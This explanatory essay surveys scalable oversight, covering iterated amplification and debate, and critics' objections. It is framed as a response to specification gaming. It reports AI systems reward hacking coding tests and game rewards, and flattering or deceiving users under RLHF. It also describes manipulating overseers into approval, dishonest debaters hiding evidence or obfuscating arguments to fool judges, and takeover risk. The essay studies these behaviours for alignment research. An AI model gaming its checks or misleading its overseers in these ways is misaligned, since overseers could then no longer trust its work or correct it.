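# Scalable oversight as an answer to specification gaming: Paul Christiano's case and its critics

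## Specification gaming and the case for stronger overseers

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Many papers call it reward hacking. The stock example, which John Maxwell brought up in a comment on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), comes from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the AI player to race, but it earned its reward by picking up power-ups, so it learned to collect them without completing the race correctly.

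Frontier language models do something similar when writing code. A developer who wants working code can reward a model for passing a set of tests, but a program that passes by a trick gets the same reward as one that works. Evan Hubinger and Monte MacDiarmid, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, discussed their research on this in Big Technology's *How An AI Model Learned To Be Bad* (2025), including how cheating on coding tests can lead to worse misbehaviour.

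The tests in that case are a proxy, something measurable that designers reward in place of what they want. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions serve as the system's reward. Human approval is a proxy too, and the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), points to language models that become flattering and deceptive under RLHF because users like such responses.

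An overseer is the person, AI model or combination of the two whose judgements supply the training reward. Scalable oversight means methods for keeping those judgements reliable when the system being judged is more capable than an unaided human. It is part of prosaic alignment, which is work on aligning advanced AI built by methods like today's, without assuming new insights into intelligence. Christiano has argued for this focus since 2016, partly because researchers already know roughly what such AI would look like and can start work immediately.

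Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on RLHF, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in September 2026. In between, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on evaluating frontier models. He developed the case for scalable oversight in two 2018 papers, one with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei and the other with Geoffrey Irving and Amodei. In August 2026, Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, publicly debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that current institutions will be unable to align superhuman AI. Irving strongly disagreed, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

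Christiano thinks that better graders and repairs to reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, as Patel (2026) summarises in *Paul Christiano*. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophe from loss of control at 4% over the following year. Two months later he said the risk of an AI takeover was closer to 10%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

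### Getting what you measure

Part I of *What failure looks like* argues that trial and error suits goals that people can measure easily over short periods. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice can't do this, because no quick measurement shows which attempt succeeded. Similarly, trial and error suits reducing reported crime or raising reported life satisfaction better than preventing actual crime or helping someone live a good life, which are not easy to measure.

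People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can search through a huge number of strategies for improving whatever can be measured. Companies, for instance, use profit to measure the value they deliver to consumers. He expects that under enough optimisation, profit will come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. He also expects police forces to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints.

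Why wouldn't people just fix the proxies? For a while they will. A city that catches its police burying complaints can survey victims of crime instead, and it can outlaw the particular abuse. But this works only while someone understands the situation well enough to say what went wrong. As the whole system grows more complex, Christiano argues, diagnosing and repairing the proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning, and that job too passes to trial and error. Trial and error again needs something easy to measure, so the repairs inherit the fault they were supposed to cure. Later still, large-scale reform meets resistance from the combined efforts of millions of systems pursuing simple goals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really will be getting richer for a time. (Part II of the essay concerns a different danger, AI systems that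 come to seek influence.)

The two papers from the year before offer the remedy for the problem the essay describes. Both introductions connect bad training signals with tasks that people cannot judge.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) begins with the point that training a system requires some way to evaluate it. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. But no single person can understand enough of an economic policy, or of the security of a large computer network, to judge whether an AI is managing it well. Waiting several years to see how a policy affects growth is far too slow for training, so developers use short-term proxies. If they reward user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, hard optimisation may produce a system that keeps up fraudulent appearances or manipulates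 users into giving high ratings.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by what a human can contribute. People can demonstrate how to pick up a block. They can't demonstrate a backflip in an unfamiliar robot body, but they can recognise a good one. In other tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to detect, so human approval is weak evidence that an answer is right.

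Christiano has illustrated the resulting dilemma with a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse. If they refuse every time, they permanently give up many things AI could do for them.

### The argument in four premises

One can set out the case for scalable oversight like this:

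1. Gaming arises where the reward is an inaccurate proxy and strong optimisation finds the errors.
2. An overseer able to assess what the system does keeps the reward accurate.
3. Developers can build such an overseer with the AI's own help, and it can keep pace with the AI.
4. A system that trains on accurate reward will do what its designers wanted.

Iterated amplification and debate are both attempts to make premise 3 true. In iterated amplification, copies of the model help a human, and in debate, two AI players argue before a judge. Premise 4 is a separate matter because a system that seeks only influence also has reason to perform well in training.

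A small calculation shows how the first two premises fit together. Suppose an overseer catches 99% of flawed outputs. Training is a search that tries many outputs, so it has many chances to find a flawed one that passes. If *p* is the chance that a flawed output passes, the chance that at least one of *n* independent flawed outputs passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 flawed outputs and 99% for 500. If the overseer were a hundred times stricter, so that *p* was 0.01%, the chance for 500 flawed outputs would fall to about 5%.

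Even with the stricter overseer, ten thousand tries bring the probability back to 63%. The probability depends roughly on the product of *n* and *p*, which is the expected number of flawed outputs that slip through. If the search grows tenfold, the overseer's error rate has to fall tenfold to keep the probability about the same. Premise 3 therefore requires an overseer that keeps pace, which a fixed panel of human raters, however careful, would not do.

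These figures depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. If the system produces only one kind of flaw and the overseer reliably catches it, more attempts don't help the system get a flawed output through. A flawed output also has to outscore the honest ones, which is harder than passing. But once a flawed output has earned reward, reinforcement learning makes similar outputs more common, so one lapse by the overseer can lead the system to produce the same kind of flaw regularly.

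### Would anyone push a proxy that far?

Several readers of Christiano's essay doubted that people would keep optimising a proxy after it had stopped being useful. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, Grue_Slinky gives the example of George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for linear optimisation and decided to let a computer plan his meals. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the options, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up on the computer's diets. Grue_Slinky considers this typical, because people try a new method everywhere, quickly notice where it fails, and stop using it there.

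Commenters had two good replies. First, Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he was free to ignore, whereas Part I concerns systems that act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. Second, the story applies to a world in which AI runs most of the economy (one commenter imagined more than 90% of it), and the history of earlier algorithms is a poor guide to that world. Grue_Slinky also objected that no sign of the process had appeared by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already widely used. The replies to this objection were weaker because they relied on the example of social media feeds optimized for clicks, and people dispute how much harm those feeds have done and whether they still work that way.

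Tobias Baumann raised a related point in the discussion under Christiano's essay. He asked why AI should make things worse when human organisations already chase what they can measure, and argued that a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals as well. Christiano granted that AI need not favour goals that are easy to measure. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with machine learning, which to a large extent means trying a bunch of things and doing more of what works. This concession ties premise 1 to current training methods, so someone who expects quite different methods to replace them has less reason to accept the premise.

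Philosophers have asked the more basic question of when maximising a proxy does harm at all. Neth starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the world has many features that matter, resources are limited, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Maximising the proxy then drives every uncounted feature down to its lowest possible value. This is because, if an uncounted feature were still above its minimum, one could cut it and use the freed resources on a counted feature to raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

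That result alone doesn't show harm. In one of Neth's examples, *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty, neither can fall below zero, the true value is *x* + *y*, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best achievable state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising happiness alone leaves *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, so the total is also 4.25. A society that starts with both at 3 therefore falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts with both at 2 gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though the proxy ignores beauty.

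Neth therefore proposes a condition for harm called Actual Balance. It holds when some uncounted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state that minimises this feature is worse than the present. Where it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Neth finds the condition plausible for a world that is at least somewhat well-rounded, and this seems right, but the theorem is about the long run and doesn't show how soon the harm comes. A more careful version of Premise 1 still holds, namely that an inaccurate proxy does damage when it neglects things that matter a great deal, those things compete with the rewarded ones for resources, and optimisation goes far enough.

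Neth also considers the remedy of optimising a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one, which is more or less what Dantzig did. Neth thinks this is a plausible policy, but it requires people to know whether true value is rising or falling. They may not know, because some effects arrive late and other causes can hide them. Dantzig's error was easy to spot, since anyone can see that a diet shouldn't include 500 gallons of vinegar. The dispute with Christiano is about how long failures stay that easy to recognise. In an exchange with Carl Shulman under the essay, Christiano said that people could probably train AI systems to avoid overt harms such as killing, for example by rewarding actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. In the failure he has in mind, those videos still look fine, and people would have to grasp facts beyond human comprehension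 to see what had gone wrong.

Rohin Shah, now head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, wasn't convinced that people would lose control in this way. In his 2019 comment he somewhat expected even Part I "to be solved by default". He thought the story seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is today, when people could plausibly use increasingly capable AI to improve it. He acknowledged that Christiano had been pushing this approach, but thought it was a natural thing to do anyway. So Shah accepts something close to premise 3 and expects it to come true without much special effort. He was still fairly optimistic in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, where he called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely.

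The closest thing to an answer in the 2019 thread was a reply by a commenter called SoerenMind to a similar argument from Shulman. Shulman thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse things like click-maximising manipulation on Facebook. SoerenMind objected that somewhat aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The plan is most likely to work if people can check the systems' solutions, but in that case human supervision would have been relatively easy to begin with. SoerenMind thought that if people could create a single system somewhat smarter than themselves and somewhat aligned, iterated amplification would probably do the rest by a kind of induction. This would require humans and AI together to keep growing more capable as alignment improved, which SoerenMind called a big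 assumption.

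## Iterated amplification: an overseer helped by copies of the system

The induction SoerenMind had in mind needs a way to improve a model slightly, over and over. Iterated amplification does this by training a model to imitate a human who works with several copies of the model. The human with helpers should do better than the model alone, so the model can improve by learning to imitate them. Its copies then make better helpers for the next round.

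### How the method works

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model X. To answer a hard question, H asks a helpful subquestion, and a copy of X answers it. After several such exchanges, H puts together an answer to the original question. They call this combination of H and the copies Amplify^H(X). X then learns to give directly the answer that Amplify^H(X) reached in many steps.

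Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. A model trained to imitate human verdicts will copy human mistakes, while one that learns from how transit systems actually turn out has to wait ten years for each new data point. With amplification, H asks copies of X which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split into smaller ones. For example, comparing construction costs can involve finding similar projects, estimating what they cost and working out how the proposed system differs.

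Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks to accept and how to weigh immediate drawbacks against much later ones. H makes these judgements, and X learns them by imitation along with the factual part of the work. Nobody has to write down a crude proxy, such as passenger satisfaction, for X to maximise. The standard for a good answer exists only in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the replies. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned in a similar loop, with a search that improved on the program's moves and a network that learned from the search. But the rules of the game determined who had won. Amplification has no such external score, so if H combines the answers badly, nothing outside the loop corrects it.

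Human time is expensive, so a second model, H′, learns to stand in for H. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ answers many more questions with help from X, which produces pairs of questions and answers.
4. X trains on those pairs.

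At first the system, X, answers at random, but the overseer, H, can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones for copies of X to answer, and X learns the answers to the harder questions too. This repeats with harder and harder questions. X stays a little behind because it imitates H working with several copies of X, and whenever X catches up, the copies improve and so does the combined system. The gain in each round can be small. X can still learn from the combined system if ten copies together do 10% better than one.

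In this version X only imitates Amplify^H(X), so it has no reward to maximise. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would learn a reward function from Amplify^H(X) and train X to maximise it. Amplify^H(X) would then be an overseer in the full sense, and premise 3 would depend on it remaining more capable than X.

### The 13th power of a permutation

A permutation σ is a rule that shuffles a set of items. For example, σ might shuffle the numbers 1 to 8 by sending 1 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 6, and 6 back to 1. σ^13(1) is where 1 ends up after 13 applications of σ. H may look up a single application but has to ask X about anything longer.

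H splits the number of applications roughly in half. To find where 13 applications take 1, H splits 13 into 6 + 6 + 1, asks X where six applications take 1, asks where six more take the result, and looks up the last step. X learned to answer questions about six applications in earlier rounds, in which H split 6 into 3 + 3. H can work out three applications alone by looking up three single steps.

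| Question | What H asks X | What H looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ^3(1) | nothing | σ(1) = 5, σ(5) = 2, σ(2) = 8 | 8 |
| σ^6(1) | σ^3(1) = 8, σ^3(8) = 4 | nothing | 4 |
| σ^13(1) | σ^6(1) = 4, σ^6(4) = 3 | σ(3) = 7 | 7 |

Without X, the halving would not reduce the work, because the full tree of questions still requires 13 lookups. Training X does reduce it, because once X can answer questions about sixth powers directly, H needs only two questions and one lookup to find the 13th power. Soon X can answer the question about the 13th power directly too.

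### The 2018 experiment

This was one of five algorithmic tasks in the paper. The others were evaluating a variable in a chain of assignments, adding up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, finding distances in a network, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point. A hand-coded program acted as H. X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but it took about twice the computation per question because the system had to generate its own training answers.

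Amplification needed far less outside help than ordinary supervised learning. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-coded program, depending on the task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. X still trained on a great many answers, but H′ and the copies of X produced them.

Christiano and colleagues say that the experiment does not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. They also chose tasks with answers that a computer can check, which made the experiment easier to run but left out the difficulty that amplification is supposed to overcome. So the result supports the claim that the training loop works when it is given a good way of splitting questions, but premise 3 also requires that such a way exists.

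### Can people split hard judgements?

The transit question is easy to divide because people already know roughly how to evaluate a transit system. Yudkowsky's 2018 objections concern problems that none of the helpers understands. He imagined helpers who each work for a single day, start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He could see no way for any number of them to invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced technique for training neural networks, except by carrying out the steps of some larger algorithm without understanding it. Their good intentions would then not stop the algorithm from doing harm. If the algorithm happened to search for whatever made the helpers report approval, Yudkowsky expected it to manipulate them, which would be specification gaming inside the overseer.

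Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out harmful optimisation, and that this would leave the method with the problem it was meant to solve. He thought misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of those pressures, combine them in ways that add capability without adding the pressures, and repeat. This argument didn't assume that combining well-meaning agents always produces a well-meaning system. He also thought that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He attributed the disagreement to different views of how far cognitive work can be split, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

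Yudkowsky's second worry was about imitation. He liked the idea that an exact copy of a decent person would avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. But he thought an AI that could copy someone exactly would already be dangerously capable, and a rougher copy might not be decent. Christiano agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible. He was relying on the amplified overseer to inspect the weaker model's reasoning, along with other methods for preventing rare disasters. He said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced he was doomed.

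In 2022 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, called the idealised form of amplification, an endless tree of people delegating to one another, "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at splitting intellectual work, even though most bureaucrats want to help. For example, a business owner who hires a lawyer usually ends up with a worse contract than an owner who knows the law. To explain this, an engineer in the discussion said that ten people can design a better device than one, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understand most of the project. The best fix for a problem with the device's laser may be a different algorithm, which someone who sees only the laser won't find.

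Wei Dai replied that economists trace most of the inefficiency of organisations to people's conflicting interests, which copies of one model wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems at startups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal. Shah made a better argument, that a company has to train every employee in its procedures, but if one model fills every post, developers have to train it in an elaborate procedure only once. Wentworth accepted this but added that anyone who relies on the argument should make testing it on humans a high priority. He was less impressed by Shah's point that 100 rounds with two subquestions each would approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents, since real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

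### Small errors over many levels

Even a good way of splitting a question can fail if the answers to its parts are slightly unreliable. In the permutation task, Amplify^H′(X) was a little less accurate at each new depth than X was at the depth below, because it needed several answers from X to all be correct.

Errors could accumulate quickly as the tree of questions gets deeper. Suppose every question splits into two, each step is correct 99% of the time, and a single mistake anywhere spoils the final answer. A tree with three levels has 7 steps and gives the right answer 93% of the time. A tree with six levels has 63 steps and is right 53% of the time. With ten levels there are 1,023 steps, and the answer is almost never right.

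Real trees can do better than this, partly because many mistakes don't matter much (a slightly wrong maintenance estimate rarely changes which transit design is best). Voting also helps. If three copies handle each step and the majority wins, an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%, and the tree with ten levels gives the right answer about 74% of the time. These figures assume that the copies make independent mistakes, but copies of one model will often make the same ones.

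H can also check answers. In the network task, the hand-coded program got two candidates for the first step of a route, tested whether each was next to the starting point, and if both were, kept the one that seemed closer to the goal. Checking can improve on X's answer without making the question smaller, but only where checking is easier than answering.

Wentworth thought some errors would spread because they were persuasive. A helper far down the tree might ignore its task and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is catchy, each level passes it on, and in a huge tree with many such messages, the catchiest reach the top. Voting does little against an argument that fools every copy. When a commenter suggested letting the tree run real experiments to test its answers, Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic.

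### Tests with people and language models

Ought (2018), a nonprofit research lab, tested how well people could solve problems split into parts. Reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours when each participant saw only a small piece. In a second experiment, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay, ten minutes each, and solved 4 out of 40. One puzzle passed through 41 people, and a bug in a single line of code was still there at the end. The lab tentatively concluded that splitting seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". These tests were harder than amplification would be, because the participants had to work through the whole tree of subquestions, whereas a trained X would answer most of them immediately. The programmers also varied widely in skill, and some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone.

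The lab then switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers, which is closer to an overseer's job. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge who can read at most 650 characters questions two experts, one honest and one malicious, about a music review. Each of the judge's questions goes to a new judge, who faces the same problem. The lab had not yet shown that this worked reliably. One tree of questions ran for over two months and 195 assignments without reaching an answer.

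Ought (2020) ran a smaller experiment on 49 claims about film reviews. Experts who had read a review built a short argument for a claim, true or false, and other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step, and a claim passed only if every step seemed valid. With the best settings, the verdict was right for 69% of the claims, and 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true. But the lab chose those settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave accuracy as low as 55%. Under a middle setting, nine false claims passed, and for eight of them the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. This is a worrying weakness in an overseer, because a system could learn to leave out evidence against its claims.

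Language models soon made larger tests possible. EleutherAI, a research group, got GPT-3 to do arithmetic it couldn't otherwise do by splitting the problems into smaller ones. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries, and so on. People could judge each step without reading the book, which made the data more than 50 times cheaper to collect.

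On 40 new books, readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, a score that some human summaries received, but the model's average was well below the human average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any of the separate steps, because errors accumulated from step to step. Some errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. People rating a higher-level summary compared it only with the summaries below it, so they couldn't notice such errors. Wu and colleagues also used a fixed rule to split the text, so they didn't test whether anyone could find a good split for a less orderly task.

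Researchers have since tried splitting tasks with much stronger models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) found only modest gains from combining human and AI judgement on 1,886 items. It tested two kinds of help. The first divided the task into subtasks, and the second showed people the AI's two best answers when the AI was unsure. The second raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%, but mainly because people adopted correct suggestions, not because they caught mistakes.

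In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) looked at this problem more closely in October, using 3,957 items from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Google's Gemini divided each task, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to people. Three-person panels were 64.5% accurate with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. On the questions Gemini got wrong by itself, however, their accuracy was only 21.8% with help, compared with 36.2% without. On detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, it was 84.9% with help and 89.7% without.

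These are comparisons between conditions, so they don't prove that the help caused the difference. The roles were also partly reversed, since in amplification the human splits up the question. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Even so, the pattern counts against premise 3, because training exploits the errors that an overseer misses, and here the overseers missed more of the model's errors when the model helped them. On 13.2% of all the items, people working alone were right and Gemini was wrong, but Shi and colleagues found no method of combining the two that reliably made use of what people got right.

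## Debate: an overseer helped by an opponent

People who reviewed Gemini's work without help missed many of its errors. Debate gives the reviewer a second AI, which wins by pointing out errors. The reviewer then only has to decide whether an alleged flaw is real, which should be easier than finding it.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues describe the game in five steps:

1. Two players, Alice and Bob, see a question.
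2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the debate and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. Each player tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, both players do best by being honest, and the judge's verdicts can supply accurate reward even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

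Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A complete answer would also depend on Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers, which neither of them has mentioned.

All the possible points and replies form a huge tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree if both players are strong, because each of them picks the most damaging reply at every turn. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a single move in Go can watch two experts play, count the score and conclude that the winner's opening was probably sound. For this to work,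 refuting one point has to be enough to win, so a player who drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii halfway through loses.

### What perfect players could settle

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a polynomial-time computer program, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Such a judge can answer some questions alone, and if one player can show it a proposed solution, it can also decide questions in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. For example, finding a factor of a large number can be very hard, but checking one takes a single division.

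With two players, Alice needs a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. In each further round, Bob can reply again, and Alice needs an answer to whatever he says. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect players can lead the judge to the right answer on every problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and problems that appear far harder, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

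Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, but Alice says there are 173. Bob asks her to split her total between the numbers up to 512 and the numbers above. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers must be wrong. Bob picks a half where she is wrong, she splits that count in turn, and so on. If she always puts the extra prime in one half and counts the other correctly, the debate could go like this:

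| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 4 | 961 to 1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 993 to 1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1,001 to 1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice has to defend the claim that 1,001 is prime. Until now, the judge has only had to check that her counts for the two halves add up to her count for the whole. The judge now tests 1,001, finds that it is 7 × 11 × 13, and declares Bob the winner. If Alice had said 172 and split it correctly each time, Bob would have had no false claim to attack. Doubling the range adds only one more halving.

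The judge may not need to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of *s* simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs, which comes to about log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million steps.

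These results are closely related to iterated amplification. Computer scientists can define PSPACE through games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or through recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In practice, amplification in its basic form relies on a person to ask good subquestions, which critics such as Wentworth doubt people can do, whereas debate has an opponent who looks for the weak point in an argument.

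All of this assumes the players have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes himself. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Debating a digit

Their one formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debates, two players who could see the whole picture took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge then decided between the two digits. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

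The test put the honest player at a disadvantage because a search program tried all nine possible lies for each picture, and the liar won if any of them worked. But the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, accuracy was only 74.4% and 59.7%. The most successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't show that part of an 8 was missing.

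The players also couldn't show the judge false pixels, whereas in a debate in words they can make false statements, and the judge has to decide whom to believe. The experiment therefore shows that competition can select useful evidence for a weak judge when the evidence is reliable. Whether a player can expose false statements in a long argument is a harder question.

### Errors that nobody can find

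In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that their team had people debate physics questions before human judges, and stopped several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, dishonest debaters made vague statements and decided later what they had meant, so the team let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, with no access to what was said afterward. No rule change stopped dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments. They could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where.

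A debater can use a simple method to defend an answer, even a wrong one. The debater chooses a subclaim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then supports it with another subclaim of the same kind, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or relying on so many false assumptions that a false conclusion is easy to defend.

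Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to have smaller prime factors, though nobody knows how to find them. A liar denies that these factors exist by picking a number *X* and claiming that there are none below *X* and none above it. The honest player can quickly prove that factors exist, so one of the claims must be false, but can't say which, because knowing that would help to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. In the physics debates, though, they found no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which were also long and could also fail because of one bad step.

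Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, 100 random checks have only a 10% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". If the players have only polynomial time, the problems that debate can reliably settle shrink from PSPACE to a class called MA, which is like NP except that the judge may use random numbers. Barnes and Christiano thought amplification probably had the same limitation, and that many important decisions couldn't be justified by an argument that small or that robust.

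### Changing the rules to prevent obfuscation

One reply is to make Alice write out every step of her argument. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Bob then names a faulty step, and people judge only that step. Bob can find the fault by checking the steps in order, so the work he needs to do grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument. In the simplest version, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and the honest player wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

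Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, a group of people look at that study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The method needs an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time, and players that can predict human judgements very accurately. It also loses much of the original appeal of debate, which was supposed to let players spell out only the disputed part of a huge argument. A model that writes software, for example, would have to document in detail why every piece of its code works.

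Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restored the branching but changed Bob's job. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She scores points if she is right, and more the further off his estimate was. The game continues inside that subclaim until it reaches a small question, which people judge.

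Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again one level down, his error shrinks to about one point, so Alice gains very little from an error she can't locate.

The same response also works against some honest arguments. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can give each 90% and be only slightly wrong about any of them, while casting great doubt on the conclusion. An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to be able to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If the only available argument is unstable, she loses even when she is right. She must also be able to answer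 every subclaim that comes up. Bob's protection against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so that number has to stay small.

A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the original theorem defined stability. The three researchers who found the error then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler game, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In it, Bob can either continue the debate on a subclaim or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she says only 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn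 the result, and Bob wins by objecting.

If Bob has a one in four chance at each of five levels, he needs on the order of 4^5, or about 1,000, debates to catch a lie. Searching the whole tree would mean checking 99^5 items, nearly ten billion. Honesty is also the best strategy for each player on every question, whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues proved that no set of rules can do substantially better for such problems while treating human judgement as a black box, something players can query but otherwise know nothing about.

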